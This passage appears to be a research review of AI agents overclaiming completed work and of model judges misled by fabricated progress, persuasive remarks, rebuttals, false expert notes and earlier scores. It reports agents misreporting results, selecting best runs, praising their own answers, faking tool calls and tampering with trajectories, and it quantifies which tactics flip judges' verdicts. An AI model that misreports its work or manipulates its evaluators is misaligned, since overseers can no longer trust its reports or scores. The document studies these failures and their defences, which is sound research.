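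Someone who has the record can catch many of these claims. When given a report and its record and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra found 60% of those the annotators had marked. When it followed a procedure based on the four categories, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

### Invented results and selected ones

An agent that reports an unsupported number may have made it up, or may have taken a real number from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in papers written by AI research agents. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, producing 135 papers. A model judge had passed only 21 of them for integrity. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

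Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results to the files the agents had produced and succeeded for 158. Of the other 53, 47 matched a number for something else and six matched nothing. After weighting the sample to represent all the numerical claims in the papers, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers matched a number for something else. Agents had reported a standard deviation as a mean, one run's result as the average of several, and a baseline's score as the new method's.

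A match in the agents' files is weaker evidence against invention than it looks, because the files contain thousands of numbers and many values will match something by chance. When the researchers shifted reported values slightly so that they were certain to be wrong, 88% still matched some entry. An invented number would therefore usually be classed as "wrong source" too. A score that matches the baseline's score on the same measure is probably a mix-up, but a result of 1.57 that matches only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds could have any origin, including invention. The 81% is best read as an upper limit on honest or careless misplacement.

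The opposite mistake is to treat every untraced number as false. The researchers' automatic checker compared the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and annotators agreed with 78 of those. But the annotators could also trace most of the results it did not certify.

There is less evidence about selective reporting. The benchmark's judge found a fault in 5% of its checks for selective reporting, compared with 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code. The lower rate may only mean that selection is harder to detect, because a run that the agent never mentions leaves nothing in the paper to check. The clearest example is InnovationEval, a case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise. Agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection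 in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the improper selection was removed. The same best-of-n problem arose on Chatbot Arena, where developers did the selecting.

The evidence is stronger for invention, where studies have measured how often agents fabricate files and how often they falsely claim a full review. Studies have also measured how often agents fail to mention files they didn't read, which accounts for about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. A case study shows that agents do pick the best of many runs, but not how often.

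### Why agents overclaim

Most of these studies do not test intent. Even Guo and colleagues, who call the behaviour "upward deception", define it as a final report that suggests the task succeeded when the agent's trajectory shows that it failed, so an honest mistake can satisfy the definition.

Some overclaims look like carelessness. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on one defective proof. In some runs, it corrected the faulty step without mentioning the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described that one instead. But carelessness should also produce the opposite error, in which agents read everything and report that they had not. OverclaimBench cannot detect such cases because it labels every run that touched all the files as complete, whatever the agent reported.

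An agent might also lose track of what it has read. This could explain why an agent that had opened 219 of 221 files reported opening them all, but not why one that had opened a single proof claimed 240. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Each collection also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of every proprietary model. The evidence from the research papers is similar. Longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the association disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for which agent did the work and on which problem.

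Other evidence suggests that agents sometimes know their reports are false. In the logs that Guo and colleagues examined, one agent's search for a drug dose ended with "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, gave nine models 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of each task contained the same facts, but one was neutral and the other added pressure, an incentive, a chance to escape checking or a conflict between goals. The share of misleading responses was about 42 percentage points higher on average in the second version. In tasks that involved reporting what a tool had returned, incentives produced the highest rate of misleading responses for eight of the nine models. Forgetting and carelessness don't readily explain why an incentive would make an agent misreport the same evidence.

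But some of these additions come close to asking for a misleading report. In one example, a department requires the agent to preserve its original conclusion without reopening the review. When the researchers increased the number of inducements from one to four for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, probably because the request had become recognisably improper. Some of what the benchmark counts as deception may therefore be the agent following instructions.

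The strongest sign of intent comes from the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that some of the agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Tool records are good evidence only if the agent cannot write to them, and these agents had found ways to.

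Smyth and colleagues favour an explanation that doesn't require intent. On a hard task, doing all the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. If the grader can't tell whether the work was done, training rewards the claim, and a report that discloses unfinished work may even score lower. OpenAI has similarly attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

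Another possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. If agents in training always did what they reported, there were no false reports to discourage. The habit of announcing completion would do no harm until an agent met a task tedious enough to leave unfinished. A better grader would not fix this by itself, because training would also need tasks that agents tend to leave unfinished. None of the experiments described so far tests which of these explanations applies to the models that OverclaimBench measured.

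### Models that learned to praise their own answers

Training against a model judge shows the mechanism more directly, because researchers can watch the behaviour develop. In the experiments with rubric judges described earlier, models learned to praise their answers or to announce that they met the rubric. Yang and colleagues describe two further cases. In SALMON, an assistant trained against a reward model guided by written principles learned to end its answers by rating them helpful or perfect. The developers then added a principle against judging one's own performance. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that was supposed to predict what software tools would return learned to insert assurances of success into the predicted output, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

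A model can also learn to look thorough without praising itself. After the training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges who did not use the rubric rated the final model higher on completeness but lower on every other quality they scored, including overall quality. Most rubrics give points for including certain material, so a model can raise its score by mentioning all of it.

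Self-praise without an answer does little to persuade a judge. In a test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive text that contained nothing about the task won fewer than 1% of its comparisons with a GPT-4 model. Self-praise is more likely to work when it accompanies real but incomplete work, and most of the false reports from coding sessions also occur in that situation.

### What developers now measure

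Developers have begun to report overclaiming in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. After o3, OpenAI tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but still misled in 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete.

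## How a system's account of its work changes a model judge's verdict

A false report raises a score only if the judge accepts it as true. *Gaming the Judge*, published in January 2026, is the most direct test of whether model judges accept such reports. Its comparison of a boastful web agent with a modest one suggested that they do, and its main experiment tested this while holding the work fixed.

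### Rewriting the reasoning of failed web agents

The researchers assembled 800 runs on 659 web tasks, such as booking a room or finding a product. They took 300 of the runs, with their success and failure labels, from an existing benchmark. They collected the other 500 themselves and had GPT-5 label them, after finding that it agreed with a human annotator on a sample of 50 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the reasoning in failed runs, one step at a time, and left every action and screenshot as it was. Two kinds of rewriting changed only the style, with one making the agent sound confident and the other making it sound careful and methodical. The other three changed the content by reporting progress that had not happened, blaming the website for difficulties, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it. Nine models that can read screenshots acted as judges.

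Confident wording raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, and a show of careful thought raised them less. Fabricated progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, the two judges in the earlier comparison of boastful and modest agents. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 29% to about 56%, and 42% of its correct rejections became passes. The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 90%", is a relative increase, not 90 percentage points. Excuses also worked on some of the stronger judges. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate by 7.8 points, about as much as fabricated progress did.

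The table shows four of the nine judges. The last two columns give the percentage-point rise in the false positive rate under fabricated progress, first with the standard instructions and then with a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed before rewriting | Rise with fabricated progress | Rise when the judge is warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
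| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 36 | 32 |

A judge's overall accuracy on honest runs poorly predicted how much the rewriting changed its verdicts. All nine judges had similar F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of successes found, but the rewriting changed their verdicts by very different amounts. The false positive rate on honest runs may be a better predictor, since the two judges in the table that passed the most failures on honest runs also had the largest changes.

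The researchers read the cases in which a judge changed its verdict and found that it had often accepted a statement that the record of actions contradicted. Judges also gave credit for effort or partial progress, and accepted a workaround as completion when the agent offered an excuse. Difficulty in reading screenshots explains only part of this. Fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it received screenshots, and still raised it by 17.5 points when it received written captions instead.

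The experiment shows what judges will accept, but not how often agents write misleading text on their own, because a second model was instructed to write it. Agents in OverclaimBench made false claims without being told to, but the benchmark counted only those in their final reports, not those in their step-by-step reasoning.

### What the extra passes do to a score

Let s be an agent's true success rate, r the share of successes that the judge passes, and f the judge's false positive rate. The measured success rate is then

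m = sr + (1 − s)f,

and the share of passes that are real is sr/m.

Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and the judge passes 80% of the completed ones, which is 32. With a false positive rate of 15%, the judge also passes 9 of the 60 failures. The measured success rate is 41%, close to the true 40% only because the 9 wrong passes nearly cancel the 8 successes the judge missed. Of the 41 passes, 32 are correct, or about 78%.

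If fabricated reasoning raises the false positive rate to 40%, a slightly smaller rise than GPT-4o's, the judge passes 24 failures instead of 9. The measured success rate climbs to 56%, although the agent has completed no more tasks, and only 57% of the passes are correct.

An agent with honest reasoning would have to complete about 63% of its tasks to score 56% from the same judge. If it completed 50%, it would score 47.5% and rank below the fabricator, which completed 40%. Weak agents gain the most because they have more failures to disguise. For an agent that completes only 10% of its tasks, the same change in the judge raises the measured rate from 21.5% to 44%, and the agent completed the task in fewer than one in five of those passes.

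### Warnings, rubrics and longer deliberation

*Gaming the Judge* tested several defences that require no retraining. One was a warning that told judges to base their decision on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. As the table shows, the warning more than halved the effect on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for Pixtral-12B. Another was a rubric method from an existing system called WebJudge, in which the judge lists the key points the task requires and then checks the run against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. With these defences, fabricated progress still raised several judges' false positive rates by ten points or more.

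The researchers also gave judges more computation. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of four reduced the relative rise in GPT-4o's false positives from about 23% to 15% when the agent only sounded confident. When the agent fabricated progress, the rise fell only from about 93% to 84%. Voting works best against random errors, and a false statement that misleads a judge once will tend to mislead it every time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer helped more, reducing the relative rise under fabricated progress from about 36% to 22%.

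A more drastic defence is to delete the agent's reasoning before the judge sees the run. This also removes useful information, since a bare list of clicks can be hard to interpret. Without the original, honest reasoning, o4-mini recognised up to 13 percentage points fewer of the real successes. Across the judges, deleting the reasoning or giving a strong warning cut verdict flips by as much as 30–40% in relative terms, but the judges also passed 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the successes. The researchers conclude that these defences make a judge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure.

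In the worked example, suppose a defence lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 30% but also lowers the share of successes passed from 80% to 65%. The judge now passes 26 successes and 18 failures. The defence appears to have worked because the measured success rate, 44%, is much closer to the true 40%, but only 59% of the passes are real, compared with 57% before. The agent also loses credit for six tasks it completed. A developer using these verdicts as training rewards would gain very little from the defence.

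### Closing messages that agents wrote themselves

Judges might respond differently to messages that agents write during ordinary work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judges on 295 customer-service runs, measuring how often each rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions tested, which included a checklist, a request to go through the run turn by turn, and a full specification of what the task required.

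The study attributes judges' errors to confident closing messages. Among failed runs, judges consistently rated those in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than those in which it claimed success. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because an agent that admits failure has often also stopped work or handed the customer to a human.

Removing the closing message is a better test. Four of the five judges improved when it was removed, but the average gain was only about 0.03. The judges did no better on a second benchmark in which agents leave no closing message. The message therefore accounts for only a small part of the judges' failure on these runs, and without it they still could not tell whether a refund had gone through. However, in a small test, rewriting honest admissions as confident claims of completion changed the outcome in roughly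 20% to 25% of cases.

Li found no such effect in software. Adding a coding agent's closing message to its patch did not make any of the three judges accept more failed patches. One possible reason is that the judges could already see the patch, so a message describing it added little. Another is that the agents wrote their messages in the normal way, whereas *Gaming the Judge* used text designed to mislead. A third is that the judges already accepted about half of the failed patches without any message, which left fewer rejections to overturn.

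A judge that sees only what the agent tells the customer cannot distinguish a faulty run from a correct one when both end in the same reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. Its input was identical for the fault-free runs, so it flagged those just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

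The judges in the customer-service study still failed when they checked step by step. A scripted support desk with one inserted fault is much easier to judge than a long conversation in which the judge must also work out what the company's policy required. To catch a false claim, a judge must have access to the record and understand it.

### Persuasion added to wrong mathematics answers

A candidate can also try to persuade a judge without making any claim about what it did. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took questions from six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added seven kinds of persuasive remarks. Some claimed that the judge had approved similar work before, that most people agreed with the solution, or that an expert had checked it. Others flattered the judge, stressed the effort behind the answer,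 asked for sympathy, or appealed to the judge's identity as a logical and accurate model. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

The largest increase in the detailed results was 8%, from an average score of 3.88 to 4.19. It occurred on a benchmark with only 40 questions, when GPT-3.5-turbo was told that it had approved similar work before. Most increases were much smaller. Appeals to past approval and to effort raised the average score most reliably, in 22 and 23 respectively of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark reported in detail. Appeals for sympathy raised it in only seven.

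Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are more mixed. Its scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and the average change was a drop of about 0.7%. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by up to 6.5%. GPT-4o apparently treated some of the remarks as suspicious. The researchers' averages for each technique include only cases where the score rose, so they overstate the gain a candidate could expect.

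Before any persuasion, GPT-3.5-turbo gave these wrong solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. This failure to recognise wrong answers is more worrying than the effect of persuasion, which was small by comparison even at its largest.

Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. The claim of past approval raised scores by an average of 2.4% when the judge was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and by 4.0% when it was the larger 72-billion-parameter version. Combining this claim with the appeal to identity raised the smaller judge's scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This was the largest increase from any of the 21 possible pairs of techniques.

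The same judge also compared 100 pairs of solutions, with persuasive remarks added to one solution in each pair. The share of wins for solutions with the remarks rose from 36% to at most 42%, and nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to increase the effect, because the judge included the persuasive remarks in its justification.

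GPT-4o was a judge in both this study and *Gaming the Judge*. Remarks aimed at the judge slightly lowered its scores on average in this study, while false statements about progress nearly doubled its false positive rate in *Gaming the Judge*. The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scales differ, but unlike flattery, a false statement about the work gives a judge an apparent reason to pass it.

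### Confident and cautious wording

Honest reports often contain cautious language because honest authors mention the limits of their work. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language lowers a paper's review score. They rewrote the key claims of 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, a quarter of which had been rejected, in cautious, neutral and bold versions. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then reviewed each version and scored it from 0 to 10.

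Cautious wording lowered the score by an average of 0.39 points, and the drop was similar for strong and weak papers. Bold versions also scored lower than the originals, by 0.10 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Neutral rewrites made no clear difference.

The researchers describe this as a penalty for scientific caution, which fits Gemini 2.5 better than GPT 5.1. GPT 5.1 took off almost as much for boldness (0.24 points) as for caution (0.26 points). It may have been responding to claims that no longer matched the evidence in the paper, which is a legitimate reason to lower a score. The cautious versions could also deserve some of their penalty if the rewriting made solid results sound doubtful.

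If judges applied a similar penalty to agents' reports, training would discourage disclosure in another way. The peer-review experiment doesn't establish that such a penalty exists, because it involved descriptions of research findings, not admissions of unfinished work.

### Claims the judge already believes

A judge may also give a claim credit because the judge agrees with it. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short arguments from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single sentences with no supporting evidence, each paired with its negation. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 received a 1 and its denial received a 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offered any argument.

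The gap averaged up to 3.4 points for some models and types of claim. For harmful or false claims, it remained even when the models were instructed to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed. In 88% of the inflated ratings the researchers analysed, the model noted that the argument lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

Judges should prefer true statements in most evaluations, and a judge that gives the bleach claim a low mark is hardly dangerous. To separate the effect of belief from that of truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model on documents about a person who does not exist. Training on documents that praised him raised the model's ratings of some bare compliments about him by five points, and training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the training was unusually heavy, with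 one version going through its 836 documents 500 times. Still, there were no facts about the person for the model to get right, so the change must have come from the beliefs it had acquired.

The same bias appeared when models graded complete pieces of work. Well-written essays lost 0.24 to 3.40 points, depending on the judge, for reaching a conclusion the judge rejected. In debates where both sides gave speeches with the same structure, the side defending the true claim scored 0.36 to 2.22 points higher.

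A candidate may therefore need less evidence for an expected conclusion than for a surprising one. For example, a judge might accept a coding agent's report that the standard fix solved the problem more readily than a correct report of an unusual cause. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not test candidates' reports about their own work. Such a bias would be hard to detect by looking for boasts, since a neutral-sounding report could benefit from it.

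### Which judges resisted, and how old they are

*Gaming the Judge* reports that o4-mini and GPT-5-mini held up comparatively well and attributes this to better visual reasoning. The caption test gives this explanation some support. However, GPT-5 labelled 500 of the 800 runs, and judges from the same developer may share its mistakes, which would make their error rates look lower than they are. This possible bias matters less when measuring the effect of rewriting a system's account, because the work being judged stays the same.

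Larger judges were not consistently less influenced by their prior beliefs. On harmful claims, the gap was 1.05 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 1.51 for the 32-billion-parameter version. A newer Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters had the smallest gap listed, 0.78.

All nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* and all fourteen in the mathematics study date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which produced the 8% figure, dates from 2023. Their exact error rates are a poor guide to current models. Li's result, from September 2026, is more encouraging, but it covers only the messages that coding agents write in ordinary use. It does not show how the same judges would respond to deliberately fabricated progress, or to a long run in which a single wrong click is the only evidence against a claim.

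## Rebuttals, earlier verdicts and stated consequences

A judge may reconsider a first verdict when someone challenges it. Authors answer their referees, users appeal moderation decisions, and a coding agent may reply when a reviewer rejects its patch. The judge may also see how someone else scored the work, or learn how a low score will affect the candidate. A good rebuttal gives the judge a reason to change the verdict. Another judge's score is at best indirect evidence about the work, and the consequences of a score are not evidence about it.

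### Challenging a verdict

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, tested whether nine models would stick to their verdicts under pressure. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They answered seven kinds of question, such as whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a machine had written a passage. Each kind had two versions, one with a choice between two verdicts and one with a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 14 tasks. On the scale, a change counted as a flip only if the score moved by at least two points.

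The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without pressure, then argued for the opposite one. Four tests each repeated one scripted challenge for ten turns: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. A fifth test mixed all four. In the sixth, another model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each turn, so it could attack the reason the judge had just given. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had flipped after one turn and after ten.

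| Challenge | Two verdicts, 1 turn | Two verdicts, 10 turns | Five-point scale, 1 turn | Five-point scale, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| False consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

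False consensus was the most effective script, and repeating it worked better than mixing it with the others. The adaptive persuader was slightly less effective than false consensus at first but kept winning verdicts throughout the ten turns, while the scripts had most of their effect early.

The paper's headline figures are higher than most of those in the table: judges flipped 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62–91% against an adaptive persuader. The first range matches the task averages for false consensus with two possible verdicts, so it reflects the most effective script rather than a typical one. In the second, a verdict counts as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded. A single persuader flipped about half of the verdicts.

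Ordinary inconsistency accounts for little of this. When the researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments, the judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts. Consistency under repetition is also a poor guide to resistance to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent, changing 9%, yet it kept 81% of its verdicts on average across the six tests, more than any other judge. GPT-5 kept the fewest, 42%.

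The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, which raised the rates. On a random sample from one safety dataset, the scripted challenges flipped 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuaders flipped about 70% on the random sample, about the same share as on the borderline items. Nobody has run the same tests on people, so it is unclear whether human judges would resist any better. Human disagreement predicts some of the instability. In the same safety dataset, false consensus flipped 37% of two-way verdicts on items that had divided the human annotators and 27% on items where they had been unanimous.

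Disagreement among models predicted later flips better than inconsistency within one model. The more evenly the nine judges split on an item before any pressure, the more likely their verdicts were to flip later. The average rank correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency when asked again. An evaluator could ask several models for a verdict and send the disputed items to a person. This would miss some unstable verdicts, and a unanimous panel can still be wrong.

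Five of the six datasets had correct answers on record. On these, 56–63% of flips were harmful under the mixed and scripted challenges, and 70% under the adaptive persuaders. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whoever is speaking to them, outweighs accurate reassessment.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the harmful share of flips depends on how often the judge was right initially. Suppose a judge is right about 75 of 100 items. If challenges flipped verdicts at random, 75% of the flips would be harmful, because 75% of the verdicts were correct. Now suppose that 30 verdicts flip and 60% of those flips are harmful. The judge loses 18 of its 75 correct verdicts (24%) and corrects 12 of its 25 mistakes (48%). Its accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, but it can still be responding to the merits of the challenges, since a mistaken verdict was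 twice as likely to flip as a correct one.

### Rebuttals without new evidence

Besides rewriting papers in cautious language, Wang and colleagues tested rebuttals on the same 100 conference papers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper, then received a reply that confidently answered their criticisms but offered no new evidence. The score rose for 81% of the papers (89% according to a figure caption in the study) and fell for none. The average gain was 0.42 points out of 10 with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT 5.1, and rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

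Random variation would have lowered some scores, so the judges were responding to the reply. But the experiment did not test a neutral request to reconsider, which might have produced some of the gain by itself. The researchers also did not check whether the original criticisms were sound. If a reviewer model had misread a paper, withdrawing the criticism would be an improvement, though a bare assertion is a poor reason to withdraw it.

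The quality of a rebuttal can affect the verdict even when the candidate has a real argument. In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models argue legal questions before other models acting as judges. They note that a legal decision-maker has to be open to persuasion but should not decide a case on the skill of the advocates. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. If AI systems argue their own cases before judges like these, the verdicts will partly reflect how well the systems argue.

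How readily a model gives way also depends on how the challenge is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and, where models disagreed, used one model's answer to challenge another's. The challenged model either received the opposing answer as a user's next message or saw it together with its own answer and had to choose the more accurate. The models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a follow-up, although the argument was the same.

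About half of the original answers were wrong, so giving way was often correct. Two other results suggest that the models were not just weighing arguments. They accepted a challenge more readily when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. A casual remark with little or no justification, such as "The answer should be C", also persuaded them more than a formal request to assess the opposing answer.

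Showing the answers together removes both the user who disagrees and the sequence of turns, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes matters more. Either way, an evaluator can consider a candidate's reply without letting the candidate talk to the judge.

### A false note from an expert

In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the judge's instructions included a sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently concluded that it had either failed or succeeded. This sentence always contradicted the verdict the same judge had reached without it, but nobody argued with the judge.

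Four agentic judges with access to the full trajectories examined about 980 runs from five datasets covering database work, file management, web research, terminal tasks and software repairs. The table pools the datasets. Its last column shows accuracy when the note contradicts every verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
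|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The figure of up to 40% that the paper reports is its average with all five datasets weighted equally. Some individual results were worse. On the database tasks, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts when given the note.

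The paper's harmful flip rate is not comparable with the one in *Jagged Judges*, because Brown and colleagues divide harmful flips by the number of verdicts that were correct before the note, while *Jagged Judges* divides them by all flips. By the second method, Brown and colleagues' rate is 60% (730 of the 1,207 flips that the notes caused), which is within the 56–70% that *Jagged Judges* reports. In both experiments, pressure made judges less accurate overall. Brown and colleagues' results also show that every judge changed a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its correct ones.

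The judges usually had the evidence they needed. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. With or without a note saying the run had failed, the judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 records were there. Without the note, it passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it described the evidence of success as strong, then wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run.

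A panel of three models classified the harmful flips by comparing each judge's runs with and without the note. In 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's, the judge reached the correct conclusion and then overrode it. The two smaller judges more often invented a fault or stopped checking too soon. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it for working in the wrong directory, although the directory was correct.

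The two Claude judges were also more likely to flip on runs they had investigated longer, so extra checking did not protect them. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and difficult runs may cause both long investigations and unstable verdicts.

Some deference to an expert is reasonable. If a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 90%, and their errors are independent, the expert will be right in three-quarters of their disagreements. A judge that cannot tell whether a report is complete might sensibly accept the expert's opinion. This reasoning is much weaker when the judge has just counted the records itself and the expert has not named any fault.

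### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of a note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible errors and asked which ones a failed run contained. Of the errors it originally left unmarked, it marked 46–65% after reading a note stating that they were present, depending on the wording. It marked only 22–24% after reading a note asking it to check for the same errors.

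Attributing the claim to a domain expert had the largest effect, 80%, compared with 62% for an unattributed claim, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another model acting as a judge. Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" reduced the effect of an automated checker's claim from 62% to 22%. Citing a confident human expert, truthfully or not, would therefore help an AI system influence a judge.

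Even a hesitant note changed some verdicts. In the pass-or-fail test, the researchers tried a note whose author said they had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged across judges and datasets, this note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

The effect of the note's placement limits what a candidate could achieve this way. The note worked best in the judge's instructions or in a final message after the trajectory. It had about half the effect when the researchers placed it inside the trajectory, as something the agent had written. The agent can write in its trajectory but normally has no access to the judge's instructions.

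Second, false claims of failure usually worked better than false claims of success. On database tasks, false claims of failure overturned 61% of correct verdicts and false claims of success overturned 34%. The figures were 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on terminal tasks. The exception was software repair, where claims of success overturned 36% of correct rejections and claims of failure overturned only 21% of correct passes. The researchers suggest that the trajectories in that dataset often contained passing tests, which made it harder to argue that the work had failed. They also suspect that the judges had seen some of the problems in training. Whatever the reason, a candidate's false claim of success might work unusually well in coding.

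### Telling the judge to ignore the note

The simplest defence Brown and colleagues tested was a single added instruction. It warned the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With Sonnet 4.6, this guard instruction reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. (The starting rates differ from those in the main experiment, so only the before-and-after comparison is informative.)

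The researchers emphasise that the guard instruction removes helpful corrections as well as harmful flips, but a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to protect than mistakes to fix. Suppose it is right about 75 of 100 runs and a note contradicts each verdict. Without the instruction, it loses 13 or 14 correct verdicts and corrects 7 or 8 mistakes, ending up right about 69 runs. With the instruction, it loses about 4 and corrects 3, ending up right about 74. The instruction is worth adding unless the notes are usually correct.

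The other defences worked less well. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each criterion barely reduced harmful flips, from 18% to 16%, but reduced helpful ones from 30% to 19%. A second review that overturned any failure without a specific fault also reduced harmful flips only to 16%, but kept nearly all the helpful ones. A longer set of guidelines, based on the judge's past runs, reduced harmful flips to 8% and helpful ones to 13%.

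The researchers wrote the guard instruction knowing which kind of note the judge would receive. A developer who has to anticipate other kinds of pressure may get less protection from it.

### Earlier scores

A note can influence a judge without claiming expertise. When an AI system revises its work after a rejection, the software that runs the evaluation may give the judge the old score along with the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score shifts the judge's new score towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

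Researchers asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Others also said that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark. The previous score was therefore unrelated to the text's quality.

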